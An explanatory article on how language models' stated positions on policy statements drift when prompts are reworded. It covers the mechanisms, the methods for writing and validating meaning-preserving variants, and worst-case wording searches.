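# Measuring how language model answers drift when the prompt is reworded

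## What the method measures and why wording can change an answer

Chat assistants run on large language models, which are programs that continue text. They will answer almost any question, including those on which people disagree, such as whether a tax should rise, whether a kind lie is wrong, or who may ask for proof of vaccination. Some researchers record these answers to learn whether a model leans to one political side. Others use models as cheap stand-ins for human respondents in market research and opinion polling. Both groups face the problem that a model may agree with a statement in one wording and disagree with it in another. To find out how often that happens, a researcher writes one question in many forms that mean nearly the same thing, puts each form to the same model, and measures how much the answers vary.

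Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, reworded policy statements from voting advice applications. One statement reads, "Organizers of events should be able to request a vaccination certificate upon entry." The passive version reads, "Vaccination certificate should be able to be requested by organizers of events upon entry." A third version keeps the active voice but replaces "request" with "make a request for". Four open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, rated their agreement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Someone who favours the policy in the first wording should also favour it in the other two.

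The *item* is the statement on which the researcher wants a view. The *template* is everything around it: the instruction, the answer options and the layout. A *variant* is a version of the prompt in which the item or the template has been changed, and it is *meaning-preserving* if a competent reader would answer it in the same way as the original. A model's *stated position*, or stance, is the view it expresses in its reply. The term doesn't imply that the model believes anything. *Drift* is a change in the same model's stated position across variants of one item, and a *flip* is drift that crosses from one side of the issue to the other. For example, a model that rates the certificate policy 6 in one wording and 5 in the next has drifted, while a change from 5 to 3 would also be a flip.

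"Drift" has other uses. A model may change its position during a conversation because of what the user says, for instance after several objections. The same prompt may also get a different answer after a company replaces a model with a newer version. The rewording method excludes both kinds of change because each variant starts a new conversation and a single model version answers them all. *Stance Drift* (2026) uses the word for a model's failure to preserve a person's position when helping to convey that person's message. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) uses it for answers to exam-style questions that change from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, when the question is reworded.

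### From probabilities to an answer

Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, describe the steps. The model turns every token of the prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers in which each position can draw on the positions to its left. The vector at the last position, its *hidden state*, then yields a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are called logits, and a function named softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

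p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Here z(i) is the logit of token i, the sum runs over all tokens, and T is the *temperature*, a number that the user sets. At T = 1 the probabilities stay as the model computed them. Lower values exaggerate the differences between tokens, and at T = 0 the program always takes the most likely token. At any other setting it draws the next token at random in proportion to the probabilities. It then adds the token to the text and repeats the process.

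Suppose a model answers "agree" with probability 0.52 and "disagree" with probability 0.48, and a rewording lowers "agree" to 0.48. If the researcher always takes the likeliest token, the recorded answer changes from "agree" to "disagree", although the probability moved by only 0.04. A researcher who draws a hundred answers per wording at T = 1 would count about 52 agreements before and 48 after, and would probably dismiss the difference, since such counts vary by about five from one batch to the next. At T = 0.1, the probability of "agree" is about 0.69 before the rewording and 0.31 after, so the difference looks substantial. Drawing a single answer per wording is the worst option, because at 0.52 two runs of the same prompt disagree about half the time.

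Suppose a model answers "agree" with probability 0.52 on one item and 0.98 on another. Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, model a rewording as a shift in the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A rewording that lowers the first item from 0.52 to 0.48 shifts its log-odds by −0.16 and flips the answer. The same shift lowers the second item only to about 0.977, and flipping that answer would take a shift about 24 times as large. The number of flips therefore depends on both the size of the shift and how far each item starts from 0.5, so a model with many items near 0.5 can show many flips even when rewordings barely shift its log-odds.

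### Why a rewording moves the probabilities

The explanation with the clearest evidence, at least for small edits, is a small margin between the model's two most probable answers. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) removed apostrophes or accents from French questions with known answers, or introduced typing errors. They sorted the questions that each of six models had answered correctly by this margin. The quarter with the narrowest margins held between 63% and 97% of the answers that the edits then spoiled, depending on the model and the number of edits, compared with about 25% if margins made no difference. *Predictive entropy*, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible answers, also helps predict which answers will change in medical models that answer questions about images. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error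 and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) finds that, given one answer that flips under paraphrase and one that does not, entropy correctly identifies which is which 82% of the time.

Heavier rewording seems to break even answers of which the model was confident. Thakur and colleagues report this effect after recasting school mathematics problems as scenes from the life of an artist or a farmer, breaking them into strings of questions, or reordering their parts. The two findings can both hold, because a missing accent is a small change that upsets only answers that were already close, whereas a new framing may have a much larger effect. The models in their experiments also wrote out their reasoning before answering, so an early difference in the working could grow over many steps. However, language models checked that the rewritten problems kept their answers, and Thakur and colleagues did not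 measure whether human readers would agree.

Items with a narrow margin are likely to flip, but the margin doesn't show why. One proposed cause is a bias toward certain option labels or positions. Models learn from text full of quizzes and forms, and they may come to favour a certain letter, or the first place in a list, whatever option appears there. Suppose a model is indifferent about a policy but gives the letter A an advantage of 0.2 in log-odds over B. It will agree with probability 0.55 if "agree" is option A and 0.45 if it is option B, so swapping the options flips its more likely answer for reasons unrelated to the policy. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work on World Values Survey questions in which the order of the options affected every model.

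Models also have habits tied to particular phrases. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) compared several wordings of the same answer options and found that models had chosen some correct answers partly because they used a short, common term. For example, "mutualism" had an advantage over "parasite-host" because of its form alone. Models had rejected other answers because their wording was stilted, and those answers did better once a more natural phrasing was available. On this view, whether a rewording helps or harms depends on how closely the original wording matched the model's training text. For that reason, English scores fell slightly under the new wordings, while Spanish scores, which had started from wordier translated options, stayed about level.

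A model may also treat wording as evidence of what the asker wants. People who write "death tax" tend to hold different views from people who write "estate tax". A model trained to continue text plausibly, and then to give replies that users rate highly, could pick up on this and answer accordingly. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests a similar effect for whole languages, in which a prompt's language probably leads the model to rely on the evidence and framings common in its training text in that language. Grammar can carry hints too. Huang and colleagues include the form "It is the vaccination certificate that organizers of events should be able to request", which many readers would take to imply a contrast with some other document. They concede that small changes of meaning may remain in their variants. When a change of wording carries information,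 a change of answer looks less like a fault. This explanation is hard to separate from mere familiarity with the wording, since both predict that a loaded phrase will change the answer.

Random sampling alone does not explain these changes. In the smaller of the two Gemma models that Huang and colleagues ran, repeating the same prompt typically moved the rating by 0.2 to 0.4 points on the seven-point scale, while rewording it without changing its meaning moved the rating by 0.6 to 1.2 points.

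### Inside the model: hidden states and word interactions

Two lines of work from 2026 try to say more exactly what a rewording does. Liu and Chu ask how far it could move the answer at most. They treat the model as a function that takes a hidden state h and returns the log-probability of some next token y. Let h₀ be the state that the original prompt produces, h₁ the state that the reworded prompt produces, and Δh the difference between them. A first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by its slope at that point, gives

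Δ log π(y) ≈ ∇ log π(y | h₀) · Δh

where π(y) is the probability of the token and ∇ stands for the slope. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the product of two vectors never exceeds the product of their lengths, so, to the same approximation,

|Δ log π(y)| ≤ ‖∇ log π(y | h₀)‖ × ‖Δh‖

The answer can change by at most the slope times the distance between the two prompts inside the model. If either factor were close to zero, rewording the prompt would hardly change the answer.

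Liu and Chu measured both factors, layer by layer, in eleven small open models, the largest with four billion parameters. They combined twelve templates with 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice sets, and added a set of open-ended instructions as a check. In Llama-3.2-3B, the slope shrank towards the later layers while the distance grew from almost nothing to about 70, and the product of the two rose. In an image classifier, by contrast, pictures of the same kind of object moved closer together through most of the network. Liu and Chu conclude that language models spread equivalent inputs apart instead of grouping them as a classifier does, which makes the bound too loose to guarantee a stable answer. Within each model family, models with a higher average bound also scored worse on an existing measure of prompt sensitivity.

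The contrast with the classifier is weaker than it looks. Liu and Chu scaled every image vector to length one, so no two could be more than 2 apart. A distance of 70 means that they did not scale the language-model vectors this way. Hidden states usually grow longer with depth, so part of the increase in distance may come from longer vectors rather than more scatter. Liu and Chu also acknowledge that the approximation holds only for small differences. Finally, a loose bound allows a large change but does not mean that one occurs.

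Their intervention is better evidence. They ran a prompt, overwrote its hidden state at a chosen layer with the state from the reworded prompt, and let the computation continue. In Qwen1.5-4B, the average gap in log-probability between the two prompts was 2.49 before the intervention, meaning one prompt gave the token about twelve times the probability the other did. Overwriting the state a quarter of the way through the layers cut the gap to 1.66, halfway through to 1.06, and three quarters of the way through to 0.73, or a factor of about two. Some of this reduction follows from the set-up, because a later swap leaves less computation in which the two runs can diverge. But the gap shrank at every depth in all eleven models, as one would expect if rewording changes the answer through the distance between hidden states.

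Huang and colleagues made the same kind of swap with political statements. They copied the state at the last prompt position from the run on the original statement into the run on the reworded one. This restored the original distribution of ratings most fully in the middle-to-late layers. They point out that this shows where the answer can be restored, but the difference in ratings may have arisen elsewhere.

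In nine of Liu and Chu's eleven models, the template explained far more of the variation in the logits than the question did. Some templates end with the cue "Answer:" and others stop after the last option, and that difference alone affects how likely the next token is to be an option letter. Much of the template's effect may therefore be on whether the model replies with a letter, rather than on which letter it gives. That would make the result less worrying for anyone who wants to know a model's view on a question.

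Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, look at the input words instead of the layers. An *interaction*, in their sense, is the effect that a group of words has jointly, over and above what smaller groups within it contribute. Their example is "green hand", an idiom for a beginner, whose meaning neither word supplies alone. To measure it they run the model with words masked out in every combination. If v stands for the log-odds of the correct answer with only the named words left visible, then

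I(green, hand) = v(green, hand) − v(green) − v(hand) + v(neither)

and the same alternating sum extends to larger groups. The interactions of all groups, added to the score of the fully masked input, return the model's score exactly. The strongest 3% to 5% of them already come close.

One of their cases asks which of four animals does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template turned a correct reply into a wrong one. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely moved, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs", which connects the negation to the right answer, fell from 0.52 to −0.06. Across 50 open models and five templates that differed only in details such as letter case and separators, about half of the strong interactions reversed sign when the answer changed, and fewer than 7% kept a similar effect. Most were unstable even when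 the answer stayed the same. Counting flips can therefore miss instability, because an answer may stay the same across a few variants when several shifts happen to cancel, and another variant could still change it.

Qin and colleagues also found that instruction fine-tuning, larger model size and worked examples in the prompt each reduced instability. Models that use all their parameters for every token were more stable than those that route each token to a few specialised parts. In every case the gain came mainly from interactions among few words, while interactions among many words stayed unstable. This may be partly due to arithmetic, since an interaction among ten words is a sum of 1,024 terms with alternating signs, and small changes in the terms can add up. The exact match between interactions and score is also less informative than it sounds, because the same identity holds for any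 function. The method describes the model's behaviour on masked sentences that no user would write.

Both accounts are based on tasks with reference answers, but neither derivation requires a correct answer, and Liu and Chu obtained similar bounds when they tracked a wrong option. It seems reasonable to expect the same mechanisms to apply to opinions, but much less reasonable to expect effects of the same size, particularly when extrapolating from models of four billion parameters to the far larger ones that most people use.

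### Two origins, and the missing answer key

Survey researchers studied how question wording affects answers decades before language models existed. Helm and Priebe trace this work to Sudman and Bradburn in 1974 and to Schuman and Presser in 1981, along with the split-sample design, in which researchers divide respondents at random, give each group a different wording and compare the groups' answers. This design can show that wording changes a population's answers but not which people's answers changed, because hardly anyone can answer a second version as though they had never seen the first. A language model can, because each run starts without memory of the last, so researchers can give the same model every wording and repeat each one many times.

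The effect of wording is still easy to overlook when models play the respondents. Helm and Priebe gave simulated shoppers fifty phrasings of a wish to buy sneakers, split the phrasings into two halves, and compared the halves as if they were two different messages. Standard statistical tests should find a false difference in 5% of such comparisons, but under some settings they found one in more than 80%. These tests assume that the shoppers respond independently, but a given phrasing tends to push them all in the same direction.

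The method also comes from robustness testing of language software, in which testers alter an input in a way that should make no difference, such as dropping the accent from "école", and count the outputs that change. Most of this work uses questions with known answers, so each change between right and wrong can be classed as an improvement or a decline. Thakur and colleagues found that Phi-4, an open model, solved 93.4% of a set of school mathematics problems as originally worded, 38.2% in every wording they tried, and 99.2% in at least one. The known answers also let them discard any rewording that no longer led to the original solution.

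Stance questions have "no ground truth response", as Huang and colleagues put it, so there is no answer key to score against. If a model accepts vaccination checks when the question is in the active voice and rejects them when it is in the passive, neither answer can be marked wrong. The researcher can score only the model's agreement with itself, for example as *consistency*, the share of an item's variants that receive its most frequent answer. Reversed statements provide a little more evidence, because a model that agrees both that organisers should be able to ask for a certificate and that they should not has contradicted itself, whatever the right policy is.

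Consistency under rewording is separate from accuracy, even when the questions have an answer key. In *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability*, one medical model answered 78.7% of questions correctly but flipped under paraphrase on 74% of its predictions. Conversely, a model that answers "neutral" to every opinion question is perfectly consistent, but its answers give the researcher no information about the issues. When there is no known answer to check each variant against, a flip counts as drift only if the two wordings mean the same thing, which someone has to judge by reading them.

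## Writing variants that keep the meaning

Suppose the item is the statement "The city should ban cars in the centre". The template adds the instruction "Do you agree or disagree?" and the options "A. Agree" and "B. Disagree". A researcher can change the statement, the instruction or the options, and the table shows the usual ways to change each.

| What changes | Example | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
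| Instruction, paraphrased | "Say whether you agree or disagree." | Same |
| Statement, paraphrased | "The council should keep cars out of the middle of town." | Same |
| Near-synonyms | "The city should prohibit cars in the centre." | Same |
| Syntax | "Cars should be banned in the centre by the city." | Same |
| Spelling | "The city shuold ban cars in teh centre." | Same |
| Spacing and layout | The same words in capitals, or after five blank lines | Same |
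| Option labels | "1. Agree", "2. Disagree" | Same |
| Option order | "A. Disagree", "B. Agree" | Same view, other letter |
| Negation | "The city should not ban cars in the centre." | Reversed |
| Semantic opposite | "The city should allow cars in the centre." | Reversed |
| Translation | "La ville devrait interdire les voitures dans le centre." | Same |

Relabeling or reordering the answer options doesn't change the question, so the researcher only has to match each letter to the option it stands for before comparing answers. Negations and opposites need more care. Someone who wants taxes to stay the same can consistently reject both "Taxes should rise" and "Taxes should fall". Rejecting both "Taxes should rise" and "Taxes should not rise" is much harder to defend, so a plain negation is usually a better test of consistency than an opposite.

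### By hand, by rule or by language model

Writing variants by hand gives the researcher full control but takes a lot of work. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used 25 variants of each survey question when training models on the opinions of particular groups. At that rate, a hundred questions require 2,500 sentences.

A less laborious method is to have people correct a model's drafts. For *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), two validators per language read model-written paraphrases of 100 sentences and corrected the faulty ones. The validators disagreed about whether a paraphrase was faulty in no cases for English, 11 for Russian and 23 for Serbian. The two Serbian validators also proposed different corrections for up to 14 more. Drafts in less widely used languages may therefore need much more human work, which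 matters when comparing a model's positions across languages.

A program that creates variants by applying fixed rules costs almost nothing to run. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered existing exam-style tests this way. By default, its typing-error rule gives each word a 50% chance of being misspelt, and its splitting and merging rules affect each word with a probability of 30%. Another rule puts five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the text. Anyone can rerun such rules and see exactly what changed. However, the rules take no account of meaning, and the default misspelling rate is higher than most people's.

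Grammar is harder to change by rule because the sentence has to contain the right parts. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) therefore combined rules with a language model. They first ran a parser, a program that labels subjects, objects and other parts of a sentence. The labels determined which of eight changes the sentence allowed, and a language model then made one of them. To become passive, for example, a sentence needs a direct object, a subject other than "it" and a main verb other than "have". "The city should ban cars" qualifies, but "The city has too many cars" doesn't because its main verb is "have". Another change turns "That the city bans cars is unfair" into "It is unfair that the city bans cars". The pipeline edits only the main clause, so in "I think that the city should ban cars" it would leave "the city should ban cars" unchanged.

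Language models can rewrite almost any text, and in bulk. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write ten variants of each of 12,000 instructions, which made 132,000 prompts with the originals. But models refuse some requests. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), the paraphrasing model refused to rewrite 31 of 53,966 benchmark questions, typically because explicit language or other content triggered its safety training. Losing 0.06% of the questions hardly matters there, but a set of questions about abortion or terrorism could lose more, and the missing items would probably be the most contentious.

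The instructions to the paraphrasing model can prevent some errors. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* instructs the model to write five paraphrases that preserve the meaning and avoid negations, which rules out turning "allow" into "not forbid". *PoliticsBench* (2026), a test based on political role-play, keeps the actors, stakes and decisions of each scenario fixed and varies only the wording. Its paraphrases are also supposed to keep the original prompt's political position, to avoid new framing. The instructions should probably include the answer options as well. Without them, the model might turn "How worried are you about traffic?" into "Are you worried about traffic?", which no longer fits the options "very", "somewhat" and "not at all".

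Model-written variants may also be too easy. In Romanou and colleagues' tests, paraphrases by GPT-4o lowered the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 by at most 0.38 percentage points, while word-level edits such as typing errors and extra spaces lowered it by up to 6.49. Most of the open models showed a similar contrast, but paraphrases lowered GPT-5's accuracy by up to 5.66 points. Romanou and colleagues suggest that models may handle ordinary rewording well. Alternatively, they suggest that GPT-4o may have standardised the language or produced the kind of text that other models handle best. If so, a study that relies on model-written paraphrases will understate how much answers drift when people do the rewording.

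### Three ways of sorting the variants

Romanou and colleagues sort their variants by the part of the prompt they affect. *Word manipulation* covers typos, split or merged words, extra spaces, and deleted short function words such as "of". *Prompt padding* adds characters before and after the text. *Paraphrasing* replaces words, rearranges the syntax or rewrites freely. *Prompt augmentation* adds a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanation. For opinions, augmentation belongs in a separate kind of study, because a persona gives the model a reason to answer differently.

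Padding gives the clearest evidence that form alone can change an answer. Adding quotation marks to both ends of the prompt cut Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy on six tests from 43.5% to 21.9%, though the questions clearly meant the same thing. But the variants that most clearly keep the meaning tend to look least like real rewording, and few users type five quotation marks before a question.

*Say It Another Way* (Chataigner, Ma and colleagues, 2025) starts from how people's language varies and defines five types of controlled paraphrase: a change of preposition ("results of the competition" becomes "results for the competition"), a synonym ("bought" becomes "acquired"), a switch between active and passive voice, a more formal style ("I got your email" becomes "I have received your email"), and a rewrite into African American English ("They are walking too fast" becomes "They walking too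 fast"). The instructions to the generating model forbid other edits. When changing a preposition, for example, the model must not replace any other word with a synonym.

This control reveals effects that cancel out in an average. On BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, the controlled paraphrases together lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy by only 0.12% relative to the original wording, but formal style raised it by 1.92% and synonyms lowered it by 1.6%. Drift in stated positions could also cancel out if formal wording made a model's answers more favourable to a policy and casual wording made them less so. Dialect is a special case for opinion questions because it may carry information about who is asking.

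Xie and colleagues designed their variants as a stress test, with five rewriting strategies and two variants for each. Applied to the statement about cars, the strategies would give roughly the following:

- *Semantic restructuring*: "Cars in the centre are something the city should ban."
- *Irrelevant context*: several sentences about the history of the bicycle, then the statement.
- *Style shifting*: "It is hereby submitted that the city ought to prohibit motor cars within its centre."
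- *Vagueness*: "The city should more or less ban cars in the centre, where applicable."
- *Structural noise*: "the city shoud BAN cars , in the centre"

Xie and colleagues call all five semantically equivalent. That may be close enough for a programming task, since most readers would still write the same function if asked to "write a function that roughly sorts a list", but it isn't true for a policy question. A ban "more or less, where applicable" is a milder policy than a ban, so a model that accepts the first and rejects the second has reasonably answered two different questions. Adding irrelevant context doesn't change the policy, but any change in the answer may reflect distraction rather than wording. A researcher who used all five variants to measure opinions would count both effects as drift.

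### Changing words and changing grammar

Kostić and colleagues compared how much changing a test's words and changing its grammar affect models' scores. They had Llama-3.3-70B rewrite each test once with synonyms and once with rearranged syntax, then gave all three versions to 23 models. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, synonyms lowered accuracy by an average of 7.72 percentage points and syntax changes by 1.64. The loss from synonyms was statistically significant for 22 of the 23 models. The gap was smaller on two other tests. On SQuAD, where models find answers in a passage, scores fell by 3.38 points with synonyms and 2.72 with new syntax. On AMEGA, a test of clinical reasoning scored out of 50, they fell by 1.25 and 0.54 points.

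Kostić and colleagues conclude that models rely more on surface vocabulary than on an abstract grasp of grammar. But their own example suggests that part of the result may come from replacing technical terms, which the rewriting model was instructed to preserve. One MMLU question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more to survival than others. The synonym version changes the correct option from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities", and another option from "Expectancy-value" to "Anticipation-benefit". A psychology student who had learned the original terms might hesitate too.

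Several other figures fit this explanation. For SQuAD, the rewriting model had to leave the answer text in the passage unchanged, and synonyms lowered scores only slightly more than syntactic changes did. On MMLU, larger models lost more accuracy to synonyms, with a correlation of 0.84 between the logarithm of model size and the loss. That would happen if some rewritten items had become nearly unanswerable, because larger models had more correct answers to lose. Llama-3.3-70B lost 9.3 points on Kostić and colleagues' synonym version of MMLU, but an average of only 0.83 points across six tests, including MMLU, under the lexical paraphrases in *Brittlebench*. The two studies also differ in their prompts and rewriting models, so this comparison is suggestive at best. Still, much of the 7.72 points may come from word substitutions that changed the meaning.

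Vocabulary could matter more than grammar for opinions too, though for a different reason. Policy statements have no answer term to corrupt, but political words often imply a position. Replacing "ban" with "outlaw", for example, adds a suggestion of crime and punishment. Making a sentence passive usually adds less new meaning.

### Checking that the meaning survived

Most researchers who check their variants start by having people read a sample. For *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025), two annotators compared prompts with model-written paraphrases. One judged that 95% of the paraphrases kept the original intent and the other 91%, and they agreed on 89% of the pairs.

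That agreement is less impressive than it sounds. If the annotators had rejected paraphrases at random, but at the same rates, they would have agreed on 0.95 × 0.91 + 0.05 × 0.09, or about 87%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With p(o) as the observed agreement and p(e) as the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (p(o) − p(e)) / (1 − p(e))

which here gives (0.89 − 0.869) / (1 − 0.869), or about 0.16, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Both annotators rejected the same paraphrase in only 1.5% of cases. They agreed that most paraphrases were fine, but hardly at all on which ones were not.

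Kappa can be misleading when rejections are rare, because its value then depends on a handful of cases. When Romanou and colleagues had three annotators rate GPT-4o's paraphrases from 1 to 5, about 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5. They therefore mixed in some deliberately poor paraphrases, about 5% of the sample, and obtained a kappa of 0.78. The poor paraphrases help check that the annotators are paying attention and using the whole scale, but they also raise the agreement because they are easy to spot. The kappa is therefore weak evidence that readers would notice a slight change of implication.

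Rejection rates vary considerably with the paraphrases and with what annotators are asked. In *Hallucination-R1* (2026), at least three graduate students judged each of 500 pairs of original and paraphrased questions, and found 83% of the first paraphrases consistent with the original. The students were asked whether the paraphrase kept both the intent and the factual reference, which is a stricter test than intent alone.

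Chataigner and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence, with human judgements on 4,452 paraphrases, reported by type. An acceptable paraphrase had to follow the instruction, keep the meaning and sound natural. They then built automatic filters for the same criteria and compared their results with the human judgements. In the table, the two kappa values are for paraphrases by GPT-4o and by DeepSeek-V3.1. Precision is the share of paraphrases passed by the filter that people accepted, and recall is the share of paraphrases accepted by people that the filter passed.

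| Type of change | Kappa between annotators | Precision of filter | Recall of filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositions | 0.76 and 0.92 | 89% | 91% |
| Formal style | 0.79 and 0.75 | 93% | 90% |
| African American English | 0.45 and 0.59 | 83% | 76% |
| Voice change | 0.51 and 0.33 | 43% | 72% |
| Synonyms | 0.23 and 0.16 | 67% | 91% |

Annotators had rejected more than half of the voice changes that passed the filter. The generating models often added synonyms, dropped content or rearranged the sentence without changing its voice. The human judgements of synonyms are not very reliable, since annotators often disagreed about whether a substitute sounded natural. Two of the three annotators were not native speakers of English, and none had expertise in African American English, so a different panel might agree more. Chataigner and colleagues also kept the original sentence whenever no paraphrase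 of it passed the filter. In a drift study this would bias the measured drift towards zero, because some prompts would not be reworded.

Automatic checks are attractive because they cover every variant instead of a sample. The simplest use an embedding model to turn the original and the variant into vectors, then compute the cosine of the angle between them. A value near 1 means the vectors point in nearly the same direction. Romanou and colleagues report an average cosine of 0.962 for their variants other than paraphrases.

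Measurements by Xie and colleagues show that embedding distance reveals little about whether a rewrite keeps the meaning. Their vague rewrites, which added phrases like "roughly" and "if applicable", were closest to the originals, at an average distance of about 0.07. The rewrites with typing errors were furthest away, at about 0.36, although a reader would normally recover the same instruction from them. A filter based on these distances would discard the misspelt variants first and keep the ones that had weakened the instruction. Xie and colleagues used the embeddings mainly to show that the five strategies change prompts in different directions, which is not evidence that the rewrites keep the original meaning.

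Entailment models test more directly whether two sentences mean the same thing, by estimating whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026), a study of stereotypes in several languages, accepts a paraphrase if its embedding similarity to the original is at least 0.7 and the contradiction score is below 0.8 in both directions. Running the model both ways is sensible because one sentence may follow from another but not the reverse. For example, if a city should ban all cars in the centre, it should ban diesel cars there, but a reason to ban diesel cars isn't necessarily a reason to ban all cars.

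However, this filter catches only contradictions. "The city should ban diesel cars in the centre" does not contradict the wider ban, so it could pass as a paraphrase. A stricter filter would require each sentence to follow from the other. For sentences meant to oppose the original, *The Missing Minimal Pair* requires a contradiction score above 0.8 in both directions. That suits the paper's purpose, but "Taxes should rise" and "Taxes should fall" would probably pass, even though a model can reject both without contradicting itself.

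Annotators checked samples of these automatic decisions, judging 200 pairs in an hour or less, which is at most 18 seconds per pair. At that speed, a reader will notice a missing "not" but may miss that "request" has become "require".

A researcher can also use an LLM judge to check whether a variant keeps the meaning. Romanou and colleagues used GPT-5 to check 2,400 questions altered by typing errors, deleted function words, or merged or split words. GPT-5 identified five in which the change had damaged information needed for the answer. Some of these changes split "greater than", and others removed an "of" or "to", which made a relation between quantities unclear.

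The human figures suggest the judge's rejection rate of five in 2,400, or 0.2%, is too low. Three experts labelled a smaller sample from the same families and agreed with each other 89% of the time. Whenever two of them disagreed, at least one must have thought the change had damaged the question, so people seem to have objected to several per cent of the variants. The judge agreed with the human labels in 94% of cases, but a judge that approved everything could reach a similar figure if people rejected about 6%.

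Romanou and colleagues used GPT-4o both to write paraphrases and to judge them. Its ratings matched the rounded human average 83% of the time, but their rank correlation with the human ratings was only 0.45. A model that changes the meaning by mistake when writing a paraphrase may well fail to detect the change when judging it. Using a different model as the judge would reduce that risk, though two models trained on similar text may miss the same changes.

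### When there is no correct answer to preserve

Romanou and colleagues count a variant as meaning-preserving if the correct answer stays the same and no information needed to find it is missing. This test is practical because annotators can check whether the question still leads to, say, option C without having to define "meaning". Changes of tone or emphasis don't matter as long as the answer stays the same.

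Opinion items have no answer key, so the test can't be used on them. The model's own answer can't replace the key, because the study measures whether that answer is stable. If the researcher discarded every variant that changed the answer, measured drift would be zero by definition.

The answer-key test is also too lenient to carry over. "Which planet is closest to the sun?" and "Which rocky planet is closest to the sun?" are different questions, but the answer to both is Mercury, so the change would pass. The same sort of narrowing in an opinion item, from "cars" to "private cars", can change what a sensible person would say. The researcher has to ask instead whether anyone could reasonably accept one wording and reject the other. Some pairs look equivalent and fail this test:

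- "The city should allow cars" and "The city should not forbid cars". A city can refrain from forbidding something by having no rule at all, while "allow" suggests permission. Survey researchers have long known that people are more willing to say that something should not be allowed than that it should be forbidden.
- "What is your view of the ban?" and "How do you perceive the ban?" The first asks for a verdict. The second can be answered with an impression, for example that the ban seems strict, which leaves open whether that is a good thing.
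- "Organizers should be able to request a certificate" and "Organizers should request a certificate". The first gives organisers a right and the second gives them a duty.
- "The city should ban cars in the centre" and "The council should keep cars out of the middle of town", which the table at the start of this section lists as a paraphrase. A council could keep most cars out with a high toll, and someone who dislikes bans might prefer that.

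None of these pairs contains a contradiction, and most would probably score high on embedding similarity. An annotator with a few seconds for each might accept them all. It helps to ask annotators to describe a person who would answer the two wordings differently. If they can do so easily, the researcher should exclude the pair from the drift measure, or at least report it separately from the misspellings and reordered options.

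The most direct check would be a split-sample survey, which gives each wording to a different group of people. If their answers also shift, the model's shift may reflect a real difference between the questions. Such surveys are expensive because they need about 1,600 people per wording to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points on an evenly divided issue. A single item with 25 variants would need 40,000 respondents.

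## Searching for the wording that changes the answer most

A researcher who writes 25 variants of an item in advance doesn't know which of them will move the model's answer. In an *adversarial* probe, the researcher instead tries many wordings, keeps the one that moves the answer furthest, and reports how far it moved. Suppose a model rates "The city should ban cars in the centre" 6 out of 7, gives nine paraphrases a 5 or a 6, and gives a tenth a 3. The average drift is small, but in an adversarial probe the researcher would report the drop to 3. The tenth paraphrase must still mean the same as the original, because a change in meaning could also explain the different answer.

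As an optimisation problem, the task is to find the variant x′ that solves

maximise D(a(x), a(x′)) subject to x′ meaning the same as x

Here x is the original prompt, a(x) is the model's answer to it, and D is a distance between two answers, such as the number of points between two ratings. Nobody can compute the true maximum, because there are too many possible sentences and no program reliably decides whether two of them mean the same thing. Practical methods instead take the maximum over a limited set of candidates. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) defines a search procedure of size K, which produces at most K candidates for each text. The search discards candidates that fail an automatic validity check and takes the maximum over the rest. The paper applies this to distances between a model's internal representations, but the same construction works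 for answers. The variant found to change the answer most is called the *worst-case wording*.

If every candidate that passes the check keeps the meaning, the result cannot exceed the true maximum, but it may fall short because the K candidates tried may not include the most damaging wording. Under the paper's convention, the maximum is zero when no candidate passes, so a zero can mean either that the answer held in every valid wording or that there were no valid wordings to test. A drift study should separately count the items where no candidate passed.

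### The worst of k paraphrases

The simplest search is to write k paraphrases, run them all and keep the one that gets the worst reply. It needs only the model's replies, so it works on commercial models with secret weights. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, built a test called RobustAlpacaEval this way. GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of each of 100 user requests, and the researchers corrected them by hand. A GPT-4 model compared the tested model's reply to each wording with a reply of its own, and estimated the probability that the tested model's reply was better. A score of 50 means the two are equally good.

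Llama-2-70B-chat scored 29.18 on average, 9.38 with the worst wording of each request, and 54.86 with the best. A user who always happened to choose the best wording would have found the model about as good as GPT-4. Across the seven models, the gap between best and worst ranged from 32 to 54 points. These models are long out of date, but the study also shows that the worst wording is hard to guess in advance, which matters for any search.

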